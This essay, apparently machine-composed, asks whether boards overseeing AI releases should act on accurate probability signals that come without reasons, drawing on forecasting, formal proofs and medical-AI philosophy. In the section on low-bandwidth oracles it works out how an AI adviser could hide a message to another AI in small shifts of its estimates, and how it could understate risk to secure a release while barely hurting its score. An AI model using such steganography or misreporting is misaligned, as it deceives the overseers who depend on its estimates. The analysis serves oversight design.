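# Should AI oversight decisions rely on accurate signals that come with no reasons?

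## What overseers decide, and what it means for a signal to come without reasons

In an oversight decision, a company, board, outside evaluator or regulator decides whether to train, release, restrict or halt an AI system. Overseers can use two kinds of input. One is a bare signal, a probability or score that comes without reasons they can examine, such as the price on a betting market. The other is a legible argument, whose premises, evidence and steps they can follow and dispute. How much weight a bare signal deserves matters most when it conflicts with a legible argument.

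Suppose a company's board has to decide whether to release a new model. It has hired a pool of forecasters with a good record, and their combined estimate is a 2% chance that release leads to serious harm. They gave no reasons for the estimate. The board also has a safety case, a forty-page document in which the company's own safety team concludes that the model is safe. The directors have read it and found no flaws in it.

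Whether the pool's 2% is close enough to "safe" for the two inputs to agree depends on how bad the harm would be. If the harm would be a thousand times as large as the benefit of release, the highest risk worth taking is about 0.1%, and the pool's figure is twenty times that.

The scene is invented but close to real practice. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* mentions in passing that Google DeepMind has used superforecasters, people with top records in past forecasting tournaments, to predict risks from one of its models.

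### Where the numbers come from

Four kinds of bare signal matter for oversight. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract costs 2 cents, a trader who thinks the event has a 5% chance expects to gain 3 cents by buying it. Buying pushes the price up, so observers read the price as a probability. In a forecaster pool, an organiser collects separate probabilities from a group and combines them into one, usually by taking the median or a weighted average. In an ensemble, several AI models, or several runs of one model, answer the same question, and whoever runs them averages the answers or counts votes. Model confidence is the probability that a single model assigns to its own answer. A user can ask the model to state it, or an engineer can read it from the probabilities the model gives to each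 possible next word.

These sorts overlap in practice. An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary frontier model run by a program that guides it through a long research process. Astral Codex Ten asked one such system, from the company FutureSearch, for the probability that the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. The run took five minutes, cost $8, and produced an estimate of 7%. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how one read the question.

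The 7% figure came with a list of 212 sources and four numbered reasons, including that more than 200 viruses cause colds and that nobody in the US routinely counts infections. Anyone who copies only the figure into a board paper turns it into a signal without reasons. So whether a signal comes with reasons depends partly on how it was produced and partly on what somebody chose to pass on.

### Three ways of lacking reasons

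In some cases, nobody could state the reasons behind a signal. Each trader in a market had some reason for buying or selling, perhaps a bad one, but none of them could explain why the price is 2 cents rather than 4. A model's confidence also comes without reasons anyone could state, though the cause is different. An engineer can print every number in the calculation, but none of those numbers is a premise in an argument. A board that demands an explanation in these cases will get, at best, a reconstruction after the fact.

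In other cases, the reasons exist but the decider doesn't have them. The board's forecasters probably kept notes, but the organiser sent only the median. A trader with inside knowledge has a financial motive to keep quiet. This gap is the easiest to close, since the board can ask the forecasters for their reasons. But twelve forecasters will have twelve sets of reasons, some of them incompatible, and the combined 2% may not be the considered view of any of them.

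A signal can also come with reasons that the overseers cannot follow. The directors would be in this position if the argument in their forty pages relied on mathematics that none of them knew. Legibility depends on the reader as well as the text, so the safety team might be able to follow an argument from which the board learns only the verdict "safe".

### A proof that people can check and cannot follow

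The most extreme example of published reasons that people can't follow comes from mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a computer language for formal proofs, and would fill about 60,000 pages on paper (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Every step in a formal proof goes down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, and there are so many steps that a computer generally checks them (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

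Alpöge also posted a short note that sketched the argument in ordinary language, but experts couldn't make sense of it. One of them told the writer of *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI: "The only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization." The case for the result therefore rested almost entirely on the formalization, which people couldn't read.

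The day after the release, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they checked. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools compared the theorem the code proves with Mathlib's statement and found them identical. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof itself.

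The proof was run through several checkers because Lean relies on a small program, the kernel, to accept every proof, and a bug in the kernel could let a false one through. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that the usual defence is to run the proof through other checkers in the hope that they do not share the bug. Such bugs are a pressing concern now because AI agents have become very good at finding them. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, links to two August postmortems on flaws in the kernel. Breitner had therefore built a checker that comes with a proof, relative to standard set theory, that it cannot accept a false theorem. The Riemann proof passed that checker too. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026), an outside mathematician, separately checked all 175,187 files, and the proof passed. Rubinstein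 later got the same result for a 76,000-line version.

Nobody needed to understand the proof to do any of this. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, writes that in theory, once the statement is right, all that matters about the proof is that it exists. Understanding the proof is a separate job that has barely begun. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked this result the least "digested" of three new AI-assisted results. Rubinstein's 265-page guide for human readers still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright.

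An object like this is a certificate: something a person can check without understanding it. It sits between the board's two inputs. The only ground for trusting a bare 2% is that the same forecasters did well on other questions, whereas a certificate gives grounds for trust in the case at hand. Unlike a legible argument, though, it leaves the reader with no idea why the conclusion is true. (A track record does some work even here. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, bet on the proof before its certification partly because nobody had yet had to retract an AI result that came with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed.)

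A person must still understand the statement being proved. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false in Lean because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake would do little damage, because no proof of a false claim would compile. A true statement that falls short of the intended one is more dangerous. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In around 38 of those cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem.

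A certificate can also accompany a readable argument without verifying it. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on an OpenAI result about fluid flow, in which the Lean proof did not correspond to the written proof.

The board's obstacle is that nobody has a formal statement of "this model will not cause serious harm" comparable to Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which number theorists accept. Parts of the forty pages might one day come with certificates, such as a proof that some piece of software has no flaw of a given type, but the conclusion the directors care about will not.

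### Scoring a forecaster who gives no reasons

When a signal comes without a certificate or an argument, overseers can judge it only by its record. Standard measures of that record include calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match frequencies, so about 20% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 20% happen. Discrimination is how well the forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A forecaster can have either without the other. For example, someone who knows that a third of the events on a list will happen, and answers "one in three" every time, is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in telling which events will happen.

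The Brier score reflects both. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to an event that happens, 20% to one that doesn't and 60% to another that doesn't. The gaps are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, which square to 0.01, 0.04 and 0.36, and the average is 0.41/3, or about 0.137. The person who says "one in three" for all three events gets 0.222, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

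Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, describes an index on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and someone who always answers 50% scores 50. The typical superforecaster scores 68.9. A person would get the same score by assigning a probability of 68.9% to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't, which gives a Brier score of about 0.097.

The squaring has a purpose. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of an event is q and reports r. The expected Brier score is

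q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the squared term is smallest when r equals q. The forecaster therefore does best by reporting their honest belief, and a scoring rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. A penalty equal to the plain gap, without the square, lacks this property. Someone who believed 20% would expect a penalty of 0.32 for reporting 20% but only 0.20 for reporting zero, so forecasters would do best to round to 0% or 100%. A proper rule removes this incentive, but it can't make the belief itself accurate.

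### How small a risk is small enough

A probability doesn't settle a decision until somebody says what is at stake. Let p be the chance that release leads to serious harm. Let B be the benefit if no harm follows and C the cost if it does, both relative to not releasing. The expected value of release is (1 − p)B − pC, and this is above zero only if

p < B/(B + C).

If the harm is a thousand times as large as the benefit, the threshold is 1/1001, or just under 0.1%. The pool's 2% is about twenty times too high. A 2% chance of harm would justify release only if the harm were less than 49 times the benefit. The formula is crude because it treats every possible harm as the same size and assumes that the board can measure harm and benefit on one scale. But it shows that a probability as low as 2% isn't enough on its own to be a reason to go ahead.

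It also shows how strong the forty-page argument would have to be. A probability of 2% is odds of 1 to 49, and the threshold is odds of 1 to 1,000. If the forecasters never saw the safety team's document, it has to lower the odds by a factor of about twenty. The directors would have to believe that they were about twenty times more likely to receive a document this convincing if release would be harmless than if it would do serious harm. That is a lot to believe, even if the argument has no visible flaw, because a company that wants to release will try to produce a convincing document either way. If the forecasters had read the document when they settled on 2%, their estimate already reflects the argument, and the board would be counting it twice.

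The low threshold also causes a problem for the pool. A forecaster who believes 2% and reports 0.05% can expect to worsen their Brier score on that question by about 0.0004, on a scale where answering 50% scores 0.25. An honest report still has the better expected score, but the penalty for a false one of that size is almost nothing, and it would turn the board's "no" into a "yes".

There are three main views on what the board should do with its 2%. The first is that it should follow whichever source has the better record, and give the forty pages weight only to the extent that similar arguments have proved right before. The second is that accuracy is still the aim, but people use a number badly without reasons, because they can't tell when it has stopped being reliable or whether it already takes into account what they know. The third is that the board owes reasons to the people who will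 bear the risk, even if the 2% is right, because nobody can find a specific error in a number that comes without reasons and have it corrected.

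## The case for acting on accuracy alone

Following the source with the better record can be the cautious choice. If that source is the forecaster pool, the board should not release, because the pool's 2% estimate is far above the 0.1% the board can accept.

Philosophers have argued for this view mainly in the context of medical AI. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, rejects it but connects it to John Rawls's notion of imperfect procedural justice. A criminal trial sometimes convicts an innocent person, but on Rawls's account the procedure is still just if it reaches the right verdict often enough, and a court can justify a particular verdict by showing that it followed the procedure. A board that always acts on a well-tested signal could defend itself in the same way after a bad outcome, even though it couldn't explain the 2%.

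### Prediction by rule and prediction by judgment

The oldest evidence for this view comes from psychology. In 1954 Paul Meehl compared two ways of using facts about a person to make a prediction, such as whether a prisoner on parole will reoffend. In the clinical method, an expert thinks the facts over, perhaps with colleagues. In the mechanical method, someone puts the facts into an equation or a table and reads off the answer. Both methods can use the same facts, including human impressions such as an interviewer's ratings. Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies comparing the two, depending on how one counts, and the mechanical method did about as well or better in all but one.

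*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) drew on 136 studies and found the mechanical method "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the clinical one. The full meta-analysis, which Grove and other colleagues published in 2000, found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. It was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. The average advantage is modest, but an equation is also cheaper than an expert, which favours the equation even when the two are equally accurate.

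This research supports bare signals less than it first seems to. Many of the winning equations were short enough for anyone to read, so the studies mostly compared rules with judgment, not unexplained predictions with explained ones. A forecaster pool is also only partly mechanical, because each forecaster weighs the facts informally before the median is taken. The research applies more directly to the directors. If they read the forty pages, look at the 2% and weigh the two by feel, they are using the clinical method. A rule fixed in advance would probably do at least as well, if there were enough past cases to set its weights.

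Organisations often turn down accurate forecasts for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed letting market prices settle policy decisions, and he has tried to sell firms internal prediction markets on matters such as sales and completion dates. In Cato Unbound's *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?*, he reports that the firms usually accepted that the forecasts would be cheap and more accurate, but usually weren't interested. One of his explanations is that people look for scapegoats when projects fail, so managers don't want a record that respected sources had doubts. A company about to release an AI model could have the same motive for preferring a written assessment to a numerical forecast.

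### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London made an influential case against demanding explanations in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and nobody is sure why it works. *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023) reports London's conclusion that the opacity of machine learning is "not radically different from routine aspects of medical decision-making". The best reason to prescribe a drug is that patients who took it in randomised trials did better than patients who didn't.

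London also argues that plausible explanations can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because of a theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return. The theory was easy to follow, but clinical trials eventually showed that it was false. Most drugs that enter development also have a plausible theory behind them, and roughly nine in ten never win approval.

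London concludes from this that a hospital needs some offsetting benefit to justify choosing readable diagnostic software over a more accurate opaque program. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 patients have a cancer, that an opaque program finds 95 of them, and that a readable one finds 90 with the same number of false alarms. A hospital that insists on the readable program misses five more cancers. London argues that a readable set of correlations may not provide a benefit that makes up for this where medicine understands the causes poorly.

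Buijsman objects that London confuses not knowing how a treatment works with not knowing why it was prescribed. A doctor who can't explain how lithium works can still say she prescribed it because it helped similar patients in trials, and other doctors can examine and dispute that reason. The objection is fair, but it also supports London's case, because the doctor's reason is a track record. A board could give the same sort of reason for following its forecasters, though it would still have no reason specific to the model in question.

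A well-known case from pneumonia care is harder for this view to explain. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. Durán (2026) notes in *Beyond Transparency* that the prediction was statistically accurate. But doctors had assumed that it described patients who all received the same care, when in fact hospitals treated asthma patients more aggressively, which is why fewer of them died. If a hospital had used the score to decide who could go home, some asthma patients would have died without that treatment.

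Critics take the case as proof that somebody needs to look inside such systems. London replies that the network correctly predicted what it had been trained to predict, and that hospitals should use a tool only for the exact decision it has been tested on. That standard is demanding for the board, which needs to know exactly what its forecasters estimated, even if it never learns how they arrived at the number. If they assumed that the company would monitor the model closely and withdraw it at the first sign of trouble, their 2% isn't an estimate for a release without those precautions.

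### What explanations are for

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that people who demand interpretability have mistaken a means for an end. She also thinks the word is too vague to be a requirement, since it could refer to a system's output, its inner workings or the justification for its answer. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary of her paper also titled *Against Interpretability*, quotes her comparison with someone who explains an answer by describing "how their neurons are firing". That description of inner workings could be complete and true and still give no reason to believe the answer.

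Krishnan proposes asking what purpose people want an explanation to serve, then looking for other ways to achieve it. Buijsman's 2023 chapter discusses three such purposes. If people want grounds for believing an output, a reliable system provides them. If they want to prevent discrimination, they can compare outcomes across groups and examine the training data. If they want to weigh a machine's answer against a person's, they can find out which features of the case each one relied on. Agreement between the two is independent evidence that they are right if they relied on different features, but much weaker evidence if they relied on the same ones.

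The board could use that last method without reading the forecasters' reasoning. It would only have to ask whether they had seen the safety case and the test results behind it. But suppose the forecasters had seen everything the safety team saw and still said 2% where the team said "safe". Buijsman points out that when two people disagree about the same evidence, we ask each of them why. A list of the features they used won't show who used them well. Krishnan's best alternative would be to compare their track records, but a safety team that has written four safety cases has very little record to compare.

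Krishnan doesn't claim to have made a decisive case for dropping the concept of interpretability. She accepts that scientists may need it when they use machine learning to look for causes, and that the public may refuse to trust systems without it.

Scott Robbins argues that an explanation is useful only to someone who can tell good considerations from bad ones, and that anyone who can do that could write the good ones into an ordinary program and do without machine learning. Buijsman seems right to reply that people can judge whether someone drives well, or has correctly identified a cat, without being able to write down the rules. Directors might likewise spot a bad argument for safety without being able to produce a formula for safety.

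### Reliability and how to recognise it

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) gives the most developed philosophical defence of opaque systems. It starts from reliabilism, the theory that a person is justified in a belief if the process that produced it usually produces true ones, even if the person doesn't know how the process works. For example, people had good grounds for trusting their eyes long before anyone understood the retina. Durán and Jongsma call their version for algorithms computational reliabilism. If a program that calculates chemotherapy doses is reliable, medical staff have good grounds for believing that a given dose is right, even though nobody can follow the calculation.

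They also argue that explanation tools don't solve the problem. Suppose a hospital buys a second program to show how the first one works. The staff now have an appealing explanation, but they need a reason to believe it is accurate, and a third program would raise the same question. Buijsman answers that the regress stops early for some tools. One kind reports the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output, and anyone can check the report by making that change and running the system again. He concedes that no such tool makes the whole system transparent.

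Everything then depends on how people can tell that a system is reliable. Durán and Jongsma take over four indicators from earlier work by Durán and Nico Formanek:

- verification and validation, in which developers compare the program's results with known solutions and with experimental data;
- robustness analysis, which shows whether a result reflects the thing under study or is an artefact of the model;
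- a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations;
- expert knowledge, meaning the judgments of specialists who build and assess the system.

They add that transparency could also be an indicator. Durán's 2026 chapter groups the indicators into three broader types: technical performance, scientific knowledge built into the system, and scrutiny of its results by a research community.

Durán argues that technical performance isn't enough, citing a notorious example. In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 ID photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals by their faces. Given a randomly chosen member of each group, the network ranked the two correctly 95.4% of the time. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that it had not just memorised the photographs. Durán still denies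 that anyone had good grounds for believing its classifications, because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network was not connected to any accepted knowledge about either.

The best-known reliabilist defence of opaque algorithms, computational reliabilism, doesn't recommend acting on accuracy alone, if accuracy means a score. Durán says reliability is a tendency to give true results across a suitable range of cases, including ones that haven't come up yet, which is more than a track record. Computational reliabilism doesn't require reasons for each output, but somebody would have to argue that a forecaster pool has this tendency for AI risks, and the board would have to be able to follow the argument.

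Durán and Jongsma also deny that a justified belief is enough to justify an action. If an algorithm detects a raised risk of infection in a premature baby, some doctors will give antibiotics at once and others will wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups may accept the same risk estimate. For the board, the equivalent disagreement is about how bad the harm would be compared with the benefit of release, which a forecaster's record cannot settle.

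### The double standard

Some philosophers defend opaque systems by comparing them with people. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, calls this the equal opacity argument and opposes it. Its steps are roughly these:

1. People often don't know what caused their own decisions, and they make up plausible reasons afterwards.
2. Institutions still trust people with high-stakes decisions and accept such reasons as good enough.
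3. AI systems are no more opaque than people.
4. It is unfair to hold one decider to a higher standard than another that is equally opaque.
5. Institutions should therefore not demand a full account of an AI system's workings. Simplified reasons, produced after the fact, should be enough.

Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, defends simplified explanations of this kind as broadly the right approach. According to Peters, he adds the condition that they should let people predict the system's outputs at least as well as human explanations let them predict human decisions.

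The conclusion still requires reasons, and a market price comes with none. Anyone defending the use of a bare signal must also assume that a decider loses little by going without reasons that may not have caused the decision. That assumption is doubtful, because a reason can be worth having even if it was found after the decision. A proof is no worse because its author first guessed the theorem in a dream, and a safety team's argument may be sound even if the team decided to approve the model before writing the argument.

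Peters disputes the third premise. He argues that even if people are frequently mistaken about their motives, their decisions may still sometimes be more transparent than a machine's. His main point is that giving a reason changes what a person does next. Someone who explains a decision by citing a belief or a principle makes a commitment and often tries to live up to it, so the stated reason becomes a better guide to their later conduct than it was to the original decision. An explanation that one program generates for another's output doesn't constrain what either program does later. Peters also mentions Jocelyn Maclure's objection that courts and other institutions have norms and checks that compensate for the failings of individual human decision-makers.

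Suppose the safety team writes that the model is safe because it cannot help a novice build a weapon. If the next model can, the team will find that model awkward to approve, and an outside evaluator can quote the sentence back to them. A median forecast of 2%, given without reasons, doesn't commit anyone to a position on the next model. Defenders of accuracy can reply that if commitments make people more dependable, their track record should show it, but it would take many releases to find out.

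### How much a single number can carry

Another argument for bare signals is that the adviser may be untrustworthy. In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, and Xavier O'Rorke discuss oracles, which are AI systems that can only answer questions. They warn that an oracle might try to gain influence by manipulating its users through its answers. One of the two designs they propose, the low-bandwidth oracle, can transmit only a small amount of information. An adviser that can only pick a number can't flatter its readers, frighten them or offer them a bargain, as it could in an essay.

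Forty pages of text can carry about 18,000 times as much information as a single percentage. A scale from 1% to 99% in whole percentage points has 99 possible answers, so one answer carries at most log₂ 99, or about 6.6 bits. Forty pages hold perhaps 20,000 words, or 120,000 characters, which comes to 120,000 bits at one bit per character, a common rough estimate for English.

Small amounts of hidden information add up if the adviser answers many questions. Suppose it shifts each percentage estimate by up to two points so that the remainder after dividing the estimate by five encodes part of a message. Each answer then carries log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits. After 1,000 answers the adviser has sent about 2,300 bits, enough for several sentences to another AI system that knows the code. The adviser's expected Brier score would worsen by only about 0.0002, which nobody would notice.

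A hostile adviser may not need a code, because the choice to release or not is a single bit. The 1% to 99% scale also suits this decision badly, because its lowest answer is ten times the board's threshold of 0.1%. Either no answer can permit release, or the board treats 1% as safe and gives up its threshold. If the board extends the scale downwards, an adviser whose real estimate is 2% can report 0.05%.

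The expected penalty for that lie is tiny, as the earlier calculation showed, and, more awkwardly, the lie will probably improve the adviser's record. If the adviser's true estimate is right, there is a 98% chance that no serious harm follows, and in that case the lie gets a better Brier score than the honest answer would have. Under a logarithmic score, whose penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the expected penalty for the lie is about fifty times as large, relative to the score for always answering 50%. But the lie still scores better than the honest answer whenever the harm doesn't occur. Under either score, the lie can show up in the record only after the harm has occurred, and it may not show up even then.

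Limiting how much an AI can communicate to its overseers protects them from persuasion, but not from basing a critical decision on a wrong answer. It works best when overseers could tolerate any of the possible answers being wrong, which is not the case for "Is this model safe to release?"

Unlike a single adviser, a pool of forecasters gives some protection against a dishonest estimate. Suppose seven forecasters honestly estimate 0.5%, 1%, 1.5%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 6%, so the median is 2%. If the forecaster at 6% reports 0.01% instead, the median falls only to 1.5%, and the board still says no. Seven copies of one AI model would offer much less protection, because whatever led one copy to misreport its estimate would probably lead the others to do the same.

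## The case that people need reasons to use a signal well

An accurate signal does little good if people trust it at the wrong times. A board that hires good forecasters, for example, gains little from their accuracy if it believes them at the wrong moments. In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman uses this problem to make a case for explanations. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that only outcomes count, and sets aside any duty to explain decisions to the people they affect. He argues that an accurate tool often fails to produce good outcomes because people who can't see its reasons misjudge when to follow it and struggle to repair it when it errs.

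### An accurate tool and an inaccurate user

Suppose a tool answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability a. Its user follows a share f of the right answers and overrides a share o of the wrong ones. The user's own accuracy is then

af + (1 − a)o.

Someone who always follows the tool has f = 1 and o = 0, and scores a. That score is hard to beat. If a tool is right 86% of the time, a user who rejects half of its wrong answers but also one in ten of its right ones scores 84.4%, slightly worse than if they had always followed it. If the tool is right 99% of the time, the user has to reject wrong answers at more than 99 times the rate at which they reject right ones to do better than always following it. On this view, reasons are useful if they help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

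Schemmer and colleagues ran an experiment in 2023 with a tool that was 86% accurate. Participants judged whether a hotel review was deceptive, saw the tool's answer, and could then change their own. They earned a bonus for each correct answer. Buijsman reports that participants were right 55.5% of the time without the tool and 53.9% with it, and that when they disagreed with the tool, they kept their own answer 72% of the time.

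Participants' reluctance to switch can't fully explain those figures. If they had switched to the tool's answer in a random 28% of disagreements, their accuracy would have risen to about 64%, because the tool was right in most disagreements. So either they switched mainly when the tool was wrong, or the two accuracy figures don't describe the same people before and after the advice. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the advice did harm, but better evidence that people don't use most of what an accurate tool offers.

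Telling people about a tool's record helps less than one might hope. Yin and colleagues told some participants that a model was 95% accurate, and those participants agreed with it 81% of the time. Participants told it was 60% accurate still agreed with it 75% of the time. Watching the model perform made more difference, but people who had seen it get only 55% of its answers right still agreed with it around 75% of the time. These results give reason to doubt that a board would weight its sources by their records, since the participants had the model's record and barely used it.

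People can also trust a tool too much. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job candidates with help from an AI system. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, and they spent less time on the task and clicked less. Experienced recruiters did better than novices with the weaker system but worse with the stronger one. Dell'Acqua attributes this to experienced people being more likely to think for themselves, which helps only if the tool makes errors worth catching.

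It is fairly sensible for people to put little effort into checking a good tool. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that organisations will find it harder and more expensive to motivate human checkers as AI becomes more reliable. Suppose that checking one answer takes a dollar's worth of effort and always exposes any error. A reward of about $7 for each error found is enough to make checking worthwhile when the tool is 85% accurate, but the reward has to be $1,000 when the tool errs once in a thousand answers.

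Advice may also discourage people from admitting that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, gave 3,132 people difficult questions that they could always decline to answer. Accuracy fell with the AI's advice, partly because the researchers chose questions on which it was wrong. But access to the advice also nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, even when the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, and confidence nearly doubled. Payments for accuracy and penalties for errors only partly reversed this. Directors also have a third option, which is to postpone the release and run more tests, and a number on the page could make them less likely to take it.

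*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pools 370 results from 106 such experiments. People with AI help did better than people alone, but on average they did about 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks rather than creative tasks, and in cases where the AI alone was better than the people. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference.

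This result is uncomfortable for Buijsman because someone who cares only about accuracy can read it as a reason to remove the person. He concedes that people who care only about outcomes have no grounds to object to an opaque system if it leads to better results despite all these problems. But he points out that high-risk systems rarely act without a person in between, and laws such as the EU AI Act require human oversight. A company could still partly remove the person by binding itself never to release a model when the pool's estimate is above 0.1%. That would prevent its directors from misusing the estimate, but also from noticing if it was an estimate of the wrong thing.

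### The patients with asthma

The pneumonia model from the previous section is the standard example of a model that accurately answers the wrong question. In the 1990s a research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. The best neural network gave a random patient who died a higher risk score than a random survivor 86% of the time, against 77% for logistic regression, a simpler method with readable weights. Another program then learned readable rules from the same data, and one of them was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

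The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. A model can predict this pattern accurately and still lead to avoidable deaths, as some invented figures show. Suppose that 10% of all pneumonia patients die, but only 5% of those with asthma, because they all go to intensive care. Without that care, 15% of them would die. A model that gives asthma patients a 5% risk is perfectly calibrated. But if a hospital uses it to send home everyone with a risk below 8%, the asthma patients go home, and 150 of every 1,000 die instead of 50.

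More testing of the usual kind wouldn't have exposed the problem. Developers normally check a model on patients it hasn't seen before, but those patients had also received intensive care, so the model would have passed. Its track record would have looked excellent until the day a hospital started to use it. (The difference between a forecast made under current practice and the effect of changing that practice comes up again later, in connection with prediction markets.)

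Defenders of opaque systems can fairly reply that a causal test would also have caught the error. A hospital network could randomly assign patients to have their admission decided by score or by doctors, then compare deaths in the two groups, without anyone looking inside the model. London's standard from the previous section already requires such a test.

How well the reply works depends on whether the testers know which patients to study. Suppose one pneumonia patient in ten has asthma, and admission by score raises the death rate only among those patients, from 5% to 15%. The overall death rate then rises from 10% to 11%. A trial needs almost 15,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual significance level. If the testers already suspect asthma, they can study those patients separately, which takes only about 140 in each group. They would still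 need a causal test, but the readable rule could have made it about a hundred times smaller by drawing their attention to asthma.

A readable rule isn't enough by itself, either. A reader who knew nothing about hospitals might have concluded from "asthma lowers risk" that asthma protects people from pneumonia. Doctors recognised the mistake because they knew how hospitals treated pneumonia patients with asthma.

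The researchers could have corrected how the neural network handled asthma, but they couldn't tell what similar patterns it had learned, so they chose logistic regression despite its lower accuracy. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Rich Caruana and colleagues described a way to avoid most of that loss of accuracy. They trained a model that adds up separate terms, most of them for a single factor and some for a pair. Doctors can look at a graph of each term and remove the one for asthma. The model was about as accurate as the best opaque methods the team tried.

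The board's 2% figure could reflect a similar mistake, for instance if the forecasters relied on the good record of earlier models that the company had released only to a few customers. The company can't run a randomised trial to check, because there is only one world in which to release the model or withhold it. The directors would have to find the mistake by asking what the estimate was based on.

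### Working out what went wrong

Buijsman also argues that when a tool gives only an output, people find it harder to challenge individual decisions and trace mistakes to their causes, which is how they improve a decision procedure over time.

Some errors are easy to diagnose from the outside. When Tesla's driving software mistook a full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the motorway, anyone could guess that the moon's shape and colour were to blame. Most errors are less obvious. Someone may also accept all the facts behind a decision but object to how they were combined, and to make that objection they need to know the method. Buijsman considers a scheme by Henin and Le Métayer in which the affected person proposes a different rule and the system is meant to show that its own is better overall. He objects that with an opaque system, nobody knows exactly where the current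 rule draws the line. Merely pointing to another system that gives the answer someone wants is not a reason to switch.

He acknowledges that knowing why a neural network failed may not tell developers how to fix it, because they have few ways of changing it other than retraining it on different data. He calls the hope of targeted fixes partly "wishful thinking", though he sees some promise in research that finds the internal parts of a network responsible for a behaviour.

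The argument is stronger for forecasters than for neural networks because forecasters can drop a false assumption as soon as someone points it out. Without reasons, the board couldn't even tell whether the forecasters had made a mistake. If a company releases ten models, each with a 2% chance of serious harm, the chance that at least one does serious harm is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. So one case of serious harm in ten releases wouldn't be very surprising even if every estimate was right. But if the forecasters had written that their 2% assumed the company would detect misuse within a day, the board could find out how long detection took. If it took a month, the forecasters would know what to change.

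### Explanations that make people agree

Many experiments have tested whether explanations help people use signals better, with disappointing results. Buijsman acknowledges that the standard tools, which show how much each feature of a case contributed to the output or what change would have altered it, have brought little or no improvement. But he argues that these tools didn't give people any understanding, because those who used them were no better at predicting what the system would do next. In his view, the experiments are therefore weak evidence of what understanding would achieve.

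He may well be right, but if he can dismiss every explanation that fails to help as not a real one, no experiment can count against him. He needs a way to tell in advance which explanations will work.

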